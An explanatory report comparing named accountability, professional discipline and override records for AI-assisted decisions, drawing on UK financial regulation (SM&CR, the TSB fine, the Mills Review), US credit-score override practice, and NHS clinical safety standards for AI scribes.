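# Named accountability and override records for AI: which arrangements can be adapted across sectors

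## What naming a person, professional discipline and override records each do

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. For example, a model may score a loan application before an employee approves or refuses the loan, or flag a scan before a doctor makes the diagnosis. Laws and company policies often treat that person as the safeguard and call the arrangement human oversight. But involving a person does not establish who has to explain a decision that goes wrong, or what the explanation can be checked against.

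Sectors have used three arrangements. Some require a named accountable person, who must answer to a regulator, a court or an employer for how an organisation uses a system. Some rely on a professional body, which sets standards for an occupation and can discipline or expel its members. Others keep override records, which list the cases where a human departed from what the machine recommended or was doing. Each arrangement does a different job, so a sector that adopts only one should not expect it to do the work of the others.

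### A loan refused on an AI recommendation

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose lending team pairs a loan officer with an AI model. An internal audit finds that the team has systematically rejected qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists she followed the workflow, the vendor argues that its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit cannot identify a single action that caused the harm.

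Suppose the bank had named its head of lending, before the launch, as the person accountable for the model. The regulator would know whom to call in, and could ask her questions the loan officer cannot answer: who tested the model on protected groups, who set the number of files per day, and why nobody noticed for so long. The regulator could also punish her if the rules allowed it. But naming her would not create a record of what happened at the loan officer's desk.

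A professional body regulates individual practitioners. It sets written standards for competent work before any dispute arises, so a disciplinary panel can judge a member's conduct against them. Expulsion has wider effects than dismissal because it still applies when the member changes employer, and it ends the member's career where the law reserves the work for members. But the body cannot discipline the vendor's engineers or a manager who never joined. Doctors and lawyers belong to bodies that can expel them, but a loan officer may well not.

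An override record supplies evidence, but it doesn't identify a culprit or set a standard. With a log of every recommendation and every human decision, the bank's auditors could count how often the model recommended refusal for the protected group and how often the officer agreed, and check whether she overrode the model more readily for other applicants. Without the log, they would have to rely on what she and the vendor remember.

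A named person, a professional body and a record each supply a different part of accountability. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, starts from Mark Bovens's account of public accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On its reading, the relation requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and some consequence. A named person is the actor. A professional body is a forum with its own standards and penalties. A record only gives the forum something to test the explanation against, and *LAAF* describes documentation as the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

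### The fields of a usable override record

An entry that an outsider can use needs six fields:

- System version. Providers update their models, and deployers (the organisations that use them) change the instructions and reference documents around them. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, the system a regulator inspects is not necessarily the one that runs the following week.
- Output shown, meaning what the reviewer had on the screen, with any score or explanation. The display alters behaviour. In an experiment that *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports, people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Displays that included the assistant's verdict helped them most when it was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence and search results helped in the first situation without hurting in the second.
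- Human decision, in the same terms as the output, so that anyone can compare the two.
- Identity of the person who made the decision, who will often not be the named accountable person.
- Time. A single timestamp proves little. The moment the file opened and the moment of decision together give the review time, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing with the time the reviewer had available.
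- Reason. "Second income missing from the model's data" and "customer complained to the branch" are both overrides, and only one of them is about the model's accuracy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions, lists recording and analysing all overrides as one item. There is no common format for these records. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standardised schema even for the part of the entry that covers the machine.

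A log needs to include the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system as well as the overrides. Without the agreements, the override rate can't be calculated, because it is the number of overrides divided by all cases in which the system gave a recommendation. The log would also miss every error the reviewer let through, since the reviewer agreed with the system in those cases. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for auditors to sample decision logs of different outcome types, positive and negative, and gives 10% of the total as an example sampling rate.

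An agreement is harder to interpret than an override, though, because the officer may have weighed the file and reached the same answer, or may have clicked "accept" without weighing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before the machine's recommendation appears, which separates the two cases. Reviewers must then do the whole task unaided, which the system was bought largely to avoid, so a bank might ask for this only on a random share of files.

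### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan files, each with a yes-or-no answer, a system gets 100 wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 of its recommendations. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. The number of errors left is therefore the system's errors, minus the right overrides, plus the wrong overrides.

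The first reviewer is right in 45 of her 50 overrides, so she corrects 45 of the 100 errors and introduces 5 new ones, leaving 60. The second is right in only 5 of 50, which leaves 140 errors (100 − 5 + 45).

| | Override rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | System errors missed | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer | 5% | 45 | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Second reviewer | 5% | 5 | 45 | 95 | 140 |
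| No reviewer | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The bank would do better to dismiss the second reviewer and accept every recommendation. His overrides are no better than random, since one file in ten is wrong and anyone who overrode 50 files at random would expect to hit 5 errors. Yet his override rate is the same as the first reviewer's. The table also shows that 55 of the first reviewer's 60 remaining errors are in files where she agreed with the machine. An auditor who read only her overrides would find just the other 5.

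*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This identifies reviewers who never override a system known to make mistakes, and so are not really reviewing it. It does not distinguish between these two reviewers, who both override 5% of outputs from a system with a 10% error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate does not necessarily mean good oversight either, and says auditors should also look at reasons, review times and individual cases. The EDPS checklist goes further, saying that if a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, its design is deficient and it should not be in production.

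The two reviewers differ in how often their overrides are right, but this is often hard to measure because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Planting cases with known answers partly solves this problem. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the method in X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank could do the same with files on which it has deliberately reversed a sound recommendation. If the planted errors resembled the real ones, the first reviewer would catch about 45 in 100 and the second about 5.

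### Three ways a human check goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites an experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants followed the two equally often, so the human check failed as a safeguard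 against discrimination. Credulity may not be the only reason, since the discriminatory system was the more accurate predictor and participants earned more by picking applicants who performed well.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them. People may do it because of workload or fear, even if they don't trust the machine. Advisers in Poland's employment service had the authority to override a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive caseloads and that local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A high agreement rate is only a warning sign of rubber-stamping. Spanish police followed the domestic-violence risk tool VioGén in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites, and whether that is too often depends on how often the tool was right. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the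 UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. The ICO does not consider that click meaningful involvement, so the legal safeguards for automated decisions apply.

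In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. One of her cases is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. People seem to have a general tendency to blame the nearest human. In four experiments on bank-loan errors, with 1,801 participants, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned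 the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The scenarios involved no real loans, but the results suggest that a loan officer working with an AI attracts extra blame even before anyone formally names her as accountable.

A rule that names the head of lending holds someone accountable who can change the caseload or withdraw the model, whereas a rule that names the loan officer adds legal weight to blame she was likely to attract anyway. An override log could help the officer prove that she had forty seconds per file, but the same log could also give her employer a list of the errors she missed. One item on the EDPS checklist is that failures should lead to a review of the whole system, "not scapegoating".

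### Five questions for every case

Whether an arrangement can move to a new sector depends partly on what already exists there, such as a licensing power or data on outcomes. Five questions make the sectors comparable:

1. Who answers by name for the system, and does that person have the power to change it?
2. What does the organisation record, and do the entries cover agreements as well as overrides?
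3. Who reads the record? *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends writing down who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It adds that one public body may hold both roles, in which case the reader and the author of the record are the same organisation.
4. What sanction follows, and on whom does it fall? Of the dimensions of accountability that Chaturvedi and colleagues traced through the literature, enforcement and redress got the least attention.
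5. What evidence exists that the arrangement changes outcomes? Chaturvedi and colleagues rated only 28 of their 122 studies as high quality, and found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them.

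## Senior managers and credit-score overrides in finance

In a UK bank, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) would already require the head of lending from the earlier example to have a regulator's approval for her job and a formal document listing what she answers for. Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The regime mostly covers people at the top of a firm and has little to do with how a loan officer handles a single file. For individual files, lenders have a separate, older practice of logging each case where an employee departs from a credit score.

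### How the regime makes one person answerable

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which the authorities found it hard to punish individuals. The regulator at the time fined only one executive over the collapse of the bank HBOS. In 2012, after traders had rigged the Libor interest-rate benchmark, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), described an "accountability firewall" that protected senior bankers, who could say that they had not known what their staff were doing or that a committee had made the decision. Parliament legislated for the new regime the same year, and it took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018 and for most other financial firms in December 2019.

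A firm divides its activities among senior managers, and the regulator must approve each manager before they take up the role. Each application includes a Statement of Responsibilities, which lists what that manager is responsible for. Larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together, so that they can spot gaps and overlaps before anything goes wrong. Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify every year that employees whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. Basic conduct rules cover nearly everyone else, including the loan officer.

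When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can pursue the senior manager under what the law calls the duty of responsibility. It has to prove that:

1. the firm breached a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible at the time for the activity where the breach happened;
3. the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

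Parliament first planned to make the manager prove that she had acted reasonably, but dropped that idea in 2016. Under FCA guidance, the test is what a competent manager would have done in the same position at the time, so the regulator should not judge with hindsight.

The conduct rules for senior managers provide a second route. They require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in a 2026 article on AI and individual accountability. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, she must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The regulators can fine a manager, censure her publicly, restrict or withdraw her approval, or ban her from the industry. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

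### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The case closest to AI is the failure of a banking platform that did not use AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers from a system it rented from Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built and ran the new platform. The customer data arrived intact, but the platform failed, and many people could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December and paid £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA together fined the bank £48.65 million.

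The following April the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. The PRA used the conduct-rule route, finding that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly. SABIS depended on many subcontractors, and Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed its ability to manage them as the project went on. Shortly before the migration, SABIS confirmed by letter that it was ready. Much of that assurance was based on what subcontractors expected to be able to do, and Abarca did not do enough to check the basis for it.

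The PRA faulted him for taking a supplier's word on something he could have checked. It did not accuse him of dishonesty or of failing to understand the code. The same standard applies easily to AI. If a vendor tells a bank in writing that its lending model is fair to protected groups, the head of lending should ask which groups the vendor tested, whose applicants it used, and which version of the model it tested.

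The evidence against Abarca came from the project's ordinary paperwork, such as the letter from SABIS. A large migration produces plenty of such paperwork, but a lending model that makes thousands of small decisions leaves no comparable record unless someone designs a way to keep one.

### Few sanctions and weak evidence of effect

Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began, and few other senior managers have faced one. The best-known is Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, whom the two regulators fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a further fine of about £1.1 million, over a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases were about Staley's own behaviour, so they don't show how closely a manager has to supervise a system.

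A low number of sanctions is hard to interpret. It may mean that managers now behave carefully because they know they are personally exposed, or that regulators find the third element difficult to prove. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own supervisor, and a survey of opinions cannot show whether misconduct fell. A better test would compare misconduct at banks after 2016 with misconduct at firms the regime did not reach until 2019. Even that comparison would be difficult, because banks were also under pressure from other post-crisis reforms.

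The regulators' penalty on TSB was roughly 600 times the PRA's penalty on Abarca. The personal fine still matters, but it probably deters mostly through publicity, since a public finding of this kind can end a career. The regime is also expensive for firms to run. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms aimed at halving the burden, partly by removing the annual certification of staff from legislation.

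Several other countries have copied the model, usually with changes:

- Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms since 2017 to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, one of which is information technology. It did this under its existing licensing powers, with no new law.
- Australia began with banks in 2018 and replaced its first scheme with a broader one from 2024. Firms register their accountable executives instead of waiting for a regulator to approve them. They must also defer part of the executives' bonuses, so that there is money to withhold if something goes wrong.
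- Singapore's central bank issued guidelines, in effect since 2021, that expect firms to identify responsible senior managers but do not have the force of law.
- Ireland stayed closest to the original. Its version, which started in 2024, has statements of responsibilities and a legal duty to take reasonable steps.

The written allocation of responsibilities seems to be the easiest part to transfer to other sectors. However, all of these regulators already licensed the firms concerned and could penalize any that ignored them.

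### No separate senior manager for AI

The UK's financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, decided against creating a senior manager role for AI, similar to the single accountable manager that aviation authorities require each airline to name. They told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that firms did not need a dedicated role, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* says the regulators believe the senior managers regime already ensures accountability for AI, because larger firms must appoint senior managers who answer personally for particular functions and business areas. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also told the committee that the FCA did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", the law firm BCLP reports. The EU, by contrast, has an AI Act that classes the credit scoring of individuals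 as high-risk.

On this view, the head of lending remains responsible for lending whether people or software do the work. Other senior managers could usually be held responsible too. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to focus on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, and notes that the chief risk officer normally manages the risk controls. It thinks the head of a business area is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to those two. At the bank whose model rejected qualified applicants, at least three people could therefore be held responsible.

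The advantage of spreading responsibility like this is that the head of lending can change the caseload or stop using the model, whereas a single chief AI officer might own the software without controlling how the lending team works. The drawback is that each of the three may assume that another is watching. The responsibilities map is supposed to prevent this, and Addleshaw Goddard suggests that firms consider where on the map they intend to place responsibility for AI.

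The Bank of England's *FS2/23*, which summarises responses to a 2022 discussion paper on AI, records respondents saying that existing governance structures and the SM&CR were sufficient to address AI risks. But in a report of 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage those risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply, and on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. A week later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts were also pressing the FCA to close gaps in its rules.

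The industry disagreed about how much guidance it wanted. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, told the FCA that some of its members would value non-binding illustrative scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a defined problem.

### The Mills Review and its five levels of autonomy

In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, which its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an executive director. Mills (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted a different accountability model. His main contribution is a spectrum that classifies uses of AI by what the human still does. He judged how well the Senior Managers Regime would work at each level.

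| Level | Human role | Example | Fit of the Senior Managers Regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises the terms of a product | Works well, with direct human oversight |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | Works well, but people may need to challenge the output effectively |
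| 4 | Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer and a person authorises it | Accountability clear, oversight harder |
| 5 | Observer | AI acts within set limits and a person monitors | Accountability clear but harder to exercise, and human control hard to evidence |

A loan officer who receives a recommendation and makes the decision herself is at level 3, where Mills considers the regime effective. The regime does establish who is accountable at this level, but it is less clear that the human check works. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested also had the final decision, and they did not filter out discriminatory advice. A named senior manager at level 3 could therefore be overseeing a check that catches very little, and would not know unless someone measured it.

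At levels 4 and 5, Mills worries about a gap between what an AI system does and anyone's ability to control it. The regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice, and a manager to show that she had meaningful control. He mentions opacity and model drift, in which a model's performance changes as conditions change. These levels are no longer hypothetical. In industry surveys Mills cites, more than half of respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as recommend them, although most deployments were limited and under human oversight.

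Mills also argues that personal accountability could restrain firms in an AI race, because a firm can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while an individual cannot pass on a personal fine as easily. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on managers believing that enforcement is likely, and the few cases so far give them some reason to doubt that.

The review did not change any rules. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that the review is a report to the FCA's board and that any adaptation of the Senior Managers Regime would need further consultation. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and strengthen what it expects firms to show about their controls. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* also expected the regime to stay the same, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

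### What the FCA published in October and November 2026

The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision of firms, discussions with industry and testing programmes. The guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to supervise firms' AI use more closely, and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. The FCA also warns about overreliance on AI providers, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, and this is close to what went wrong at TSB.

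The FCA met the committee's deadline, but it is disputed whether it answered the committee's question. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thinks the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

On 24 November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), its central message is that firms using agentic AI keep their regulatory obligations, and so do their senior managers. They therefore cannot shift the blame to the agent, but this principle does not settle how much checking is enough.

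### Reasonable steps when nobody fully understands the model

Managers complain that they cannot know in advance what would count as reasonable. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the argument that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect senior managers to have some understanding of them. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the Treasury Committee heard evidence of managers struggling to assess opaque tools, and that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a vendor does not disclose how its product works. Fear of personal liability may also be discouraging some firms from using AI at all.

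The FCA's reply is stronger than it may sound, because a manager can understand how a system behaves without understanding its internals. Few bank executives could explain in detail how their payment systems work. The head of lending can know how often and for which applicants the model is wrong, what happens when it fails, and who is authorised to switch it off. Abarca's case depended on this sort of knowledge.

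The reply works less well for models that change often. If the vendor updates the model in June, the tests that the head of lending approved in March were run on a version the bank no longer uses. Mills accepts that one-time validation does not suit these systems and recommends testing that continues in live operation. A bank could ask its vendor for notice of every update and the option of returning to the previous version, and could rerun the same set of test applications after each update. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get either term from the vendor, and the FCA would then have to decide whether buying the product anyway was reasonable.

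A hypothetical case from Addleshaw Goddard tests the standard. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Her advisers have warned that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that nobody can yet remove, and the firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm believes there would be strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the matter arguable under the current regime.

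In this example, 95% of customers save time but 5% suffer a serious loss, so the proportions alone are a poor guide to whether the tool was worth using. A firm that handles 10,000 cases a month would badly fail 500 customers every month. The tool should be compared with the previous process, in which human staff may also have failed some customers badly.

Her decision to launch looks defensible if the pilot was honest. Her conduct afterwards is harder to excuse, because a 5% failure rate is easy to find. If staff can recognise a failure, a review of 100 randomly chosen finished cases would find none only about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). A review of 10 would find at least one 40% of the time. A manager who let the tool run for six months without such a check would struggle to argue that she had taken reasonable steps. If she sampled in the first week, found the failures and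 sent the risky types of case back to human staff, she would have a good defence, although some customers would still have suffered.

The standard becomes uncertain when failures are rare. If the tool fails badly in one case in 1,000, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. The manager would need a much larger sample, or a good system for spotting patterns in complaints. Neither the duty of responsibility nor the conduct rules specify how large the sample should be.

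### How lenders record departures from a credit score

Consumer lenders have compared human decisions with a machine's recommendation for decades. A credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender sets a cut-off score for approval. Refusing an applicant who scores above the cut-off is a high-side override, and accepting one who scores below it is a low-side override.

The employee who overrides the score enters a reason code from a fixed list. US bank examiners distinguish three types of override. An informational override relies on facts the score does not include, such as large savings at the same bank. A policy override applies the lender's own rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. In an intuitional override, the employee disagrees with the score. Each type calls for a different response. Frequent informational overrides suggest that the model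 lacks a variable, while frequent intuitional ones suggest that staff need better guidance or less discretion.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 7,000 pass the credit-score cutoff and 3,000 fail. Staff refuse 350 of those who passed and accept 150 of those who failed, so the override rate is 5% in each group and 5% overall. The lender can calculate these rates because it keeps every application, including those where staff followed the score.

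The lender can also check whether the low-side overrides were wise, since those applicants received loans. Suppose 18 of the 150 (12%) default, where the score predicted 20%. The staff evidently had information that the model lacked. But if applicants just above the cut-off default at a rate of 8%, the overrides still produced worse loans than the lender normally accepts. The lender can't check the 350 high-side overrides this way, because those applicants never received loans. It could learn whether such applicants would repay only by lending to a few of them at random.

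US law requires a lender to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal and to keep the application records for 25 months. The reason code for a high-side override therefore has to match what the lender told the applicant. Low-side override codes have no such external check, so lenders are more likely to record them carelessly.

### What examiners look for in the overrides

US examiners read override records to find unequal treatment. Two identical files get the same score, so discrimination by staff is most likely to appear in the overrides. The fair-lending procedures that the US banking agencies adopted in 2009 set out one comparison for overrides above the cutoff score and another for those below it.

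For low-side overrides, the examiner identifies the lender's reasons for accepting majority-group applicants who scored below the cut-off, then checks whether any of those reasons also applied to minority applicants whom the lender refused despite similar or better scores. Suppose the cut-off is 620 and a lender accepted a man who scored 605 because he had been a customer for ten years. If it refused a woman who scored 610 and had also been a customer for ten years, it has to explain the difference. For high-side overrides, the examiner starts with the lender's reasons for refusing minority applicants who met the cut-off. If the lender refused a woman who scored 650 because she had recently changed jobs, the examiner looks for men who scored 650 or less, had also recently changed jobs, and still got the loan.

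This test does not require knowing whether anyone would have repaid, so it avoids the gap in the outcome data. It does require knowing which groups applicants belong to. US mortgage lenders must collect data on race and sex, but for most other loans the law generally forbids lenders to ask, and examiners have to infer group membership from clues such as names. The test also covers only the behaviour of staff, so an examiner who compares overrides will not see whether the score itself disadvantages a group.

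Consequences usually fall on the lender, which may have to compensate applicants or pay a penalty. The United States has no general equivalent of the UK regime, so no senior manager has to answer for the pattern as the head of lending would in London. The UK regime does not require a log of this kind for every lending decision. The PRA comes closest to combining a responsible manager with such a log in SS1/23, its 2023 statement on model risk. There it expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for how the bank manages model risk as a whole. Addleshaw Goddard lists SS1/23 among the existing frameworks that the regulators consider applicable to AI.

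### Which US model-risk guidance applies

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which was the main US guidance for 15 years. It called for banks to track overrides and analyse their outcomes. Under the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The EDPS checklist applies the same reasoning to systems that need frequent intervention.

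In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance on model risk management. The new guidance still covers ordinary credit scorecards but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't give banks a method for monitoring an AI agent that assesses loan applications.

Override monitoring would have to change for such an agent. At level 5 of the Mills spectrum, nobody decides individual applications, so there are no human decisions to compare with the agent's, and an override rate of zero is uninformative. The bank could record each time a person stops the agent or changes its limits, and have staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's answer. It could then monitor disagreements in that sample as it monitors overrides now, and the head of lending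 could show the results to the regulator.

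## Clinical safety officers and recorded alert overrides in medicine

England's National Health Service (NHS) assigns a named person to each piece of software, whereas the UK's senior managers regime makes a person answer for part of a business. Before a hospital uses a new system on patients, a registered clinician known as a clinical safety officer is supposed to review its risks and approve it. Hospitals in several countries have also for decades recorded when doctors dismiss a computer's warning about a drug. Researchers have compared these records with patients' charts, so they can often check whether the doctor was right, while lenders can't check whether they were right to refuse an applicant.

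### Two standards and a registered clinician

Two standards govern the clinical risks of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, such as hospital trusts and general practices. Both date from 2009 and cover all health IT, including electronic records and prescribing systems that involve no AI. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025) that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each organisation has to make its own assessment. A product that works well in a quiet clinic may be dangerous in an emergency department where nobody has time to check its output.

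Each standard requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with training in clinical risk and a current professional registration, for example with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors. The work usually proceeds in this order:

1. The officer and colleagues go through the product function by function and ask how each one could harm a patient.
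2. They enter every danger in a hazard log, with its possible effect on patients, the measures that reduce it and the risk that remains.
3. They write a clinical safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe to release.
4. The officer signs off the documents.
5. The organisation logs safety incidents while the product is in use and reassesses the risks when something changes.

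The officer is not a named accountable person in the way the head of lending is. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide from a consultancy in the field, stresses that accountability stays with an organisation's top management, "contrary to what is often said". The officer contributes professional judgement and backs it with her professional registration. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) counts this among the standards' main strengths, because the signature brings "a very personal sense of jeopardy". A doctor who signed a safety case without reading it could in principle have to answer to her professional body as well as her employer.

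A clinical safety officer's professional risk depends on which body they are registered with. The standard requires only registration with "an appropriate professional body", and Safehand notes that this allows clinicians registered overseas. A medical regulator in another country may not take much interest in software at an English hospital.

### A note-taking tool under both standards

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. If it is, its supplier has to register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The two DCB standards apply to both kinds of tool.

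NHS England warns that a scribe may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a patient says that her father had bowel cancer and she is afraid she has it too, and the draft note lists bowel cancer as her diagnosis. The two hazard logs might deal with this as follows:

| | Supplier's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The model reads a worry or a family history as a diagnosis | A clinician in a busy clinic files the note without reading it |
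| Harm | A false diagnosis enters the draft | Another doctor relies on the false diagnosis |
| Controls | Tests on recorded consultations; a link from each diagnosis to the words behind it | Training; time to review drafts; regular audits of filed notes |
| Evidence | Error rates for different accents and specialties | Results of a pilot in the same clinic |

Both parties rely on the clinician to read the draft, and NHS England tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve outputs before acting on them. It also lists automation bias as a risk of these tools. The clinician's review, the main protection against a false diagnosis, is therefore unreliable, and the hospital's log should record careless review as a separate hazard.

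The hospital can measure how carefully clinicians review drafts. If the software stores both the draft and the final note, the differences between them are an override record. Suppose an audit finds that one draft in 20 contains a significant error. About 15 of every 300 drafts would then contain one, so a clinician who has filed 300 without changing a word is almost certainly not reading them. NHS England expects hospitals to audit notes and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also suggests asking how long the supplier keeps the audio and transcripts. Once these are deleted, an auditor can no longer establish what the patient said.

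Suppliers face few external checks. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks for completeness and endorses none of them. Suppliers on the registry need at least a Class 1 registration with the MHRA, the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers mostly declare their own compliance. The hospital's safety officer may therefore be the first person outside the company to examine the evidence closely.

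If an AI scribe fails, responsibility tends to fall on its users. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians are professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects for them. In June 2025 NHS England warned practices against non-compliant tools, and SSLMCs, a body that represents family doctors, reported its position that liability for using one sits with the deploying organisation or the individual clinician. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS’s digital blind spot* that the warning exposed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits a doctor who downloaded a scribe to save time, because she could hardly have assessed its hazards herself.

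### Most NHS software has no documented safety case

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to comply with DCB0129. Developers must declare compliance to connect their software to national NHS services, according to NHS England's *Clinical safety*. For some products, NHS England's safety group reviews the hazard log and safety case before issuing an authority to release. Under one set of supplier requirements, NHS England would not certify a company without a clinical safety officer.

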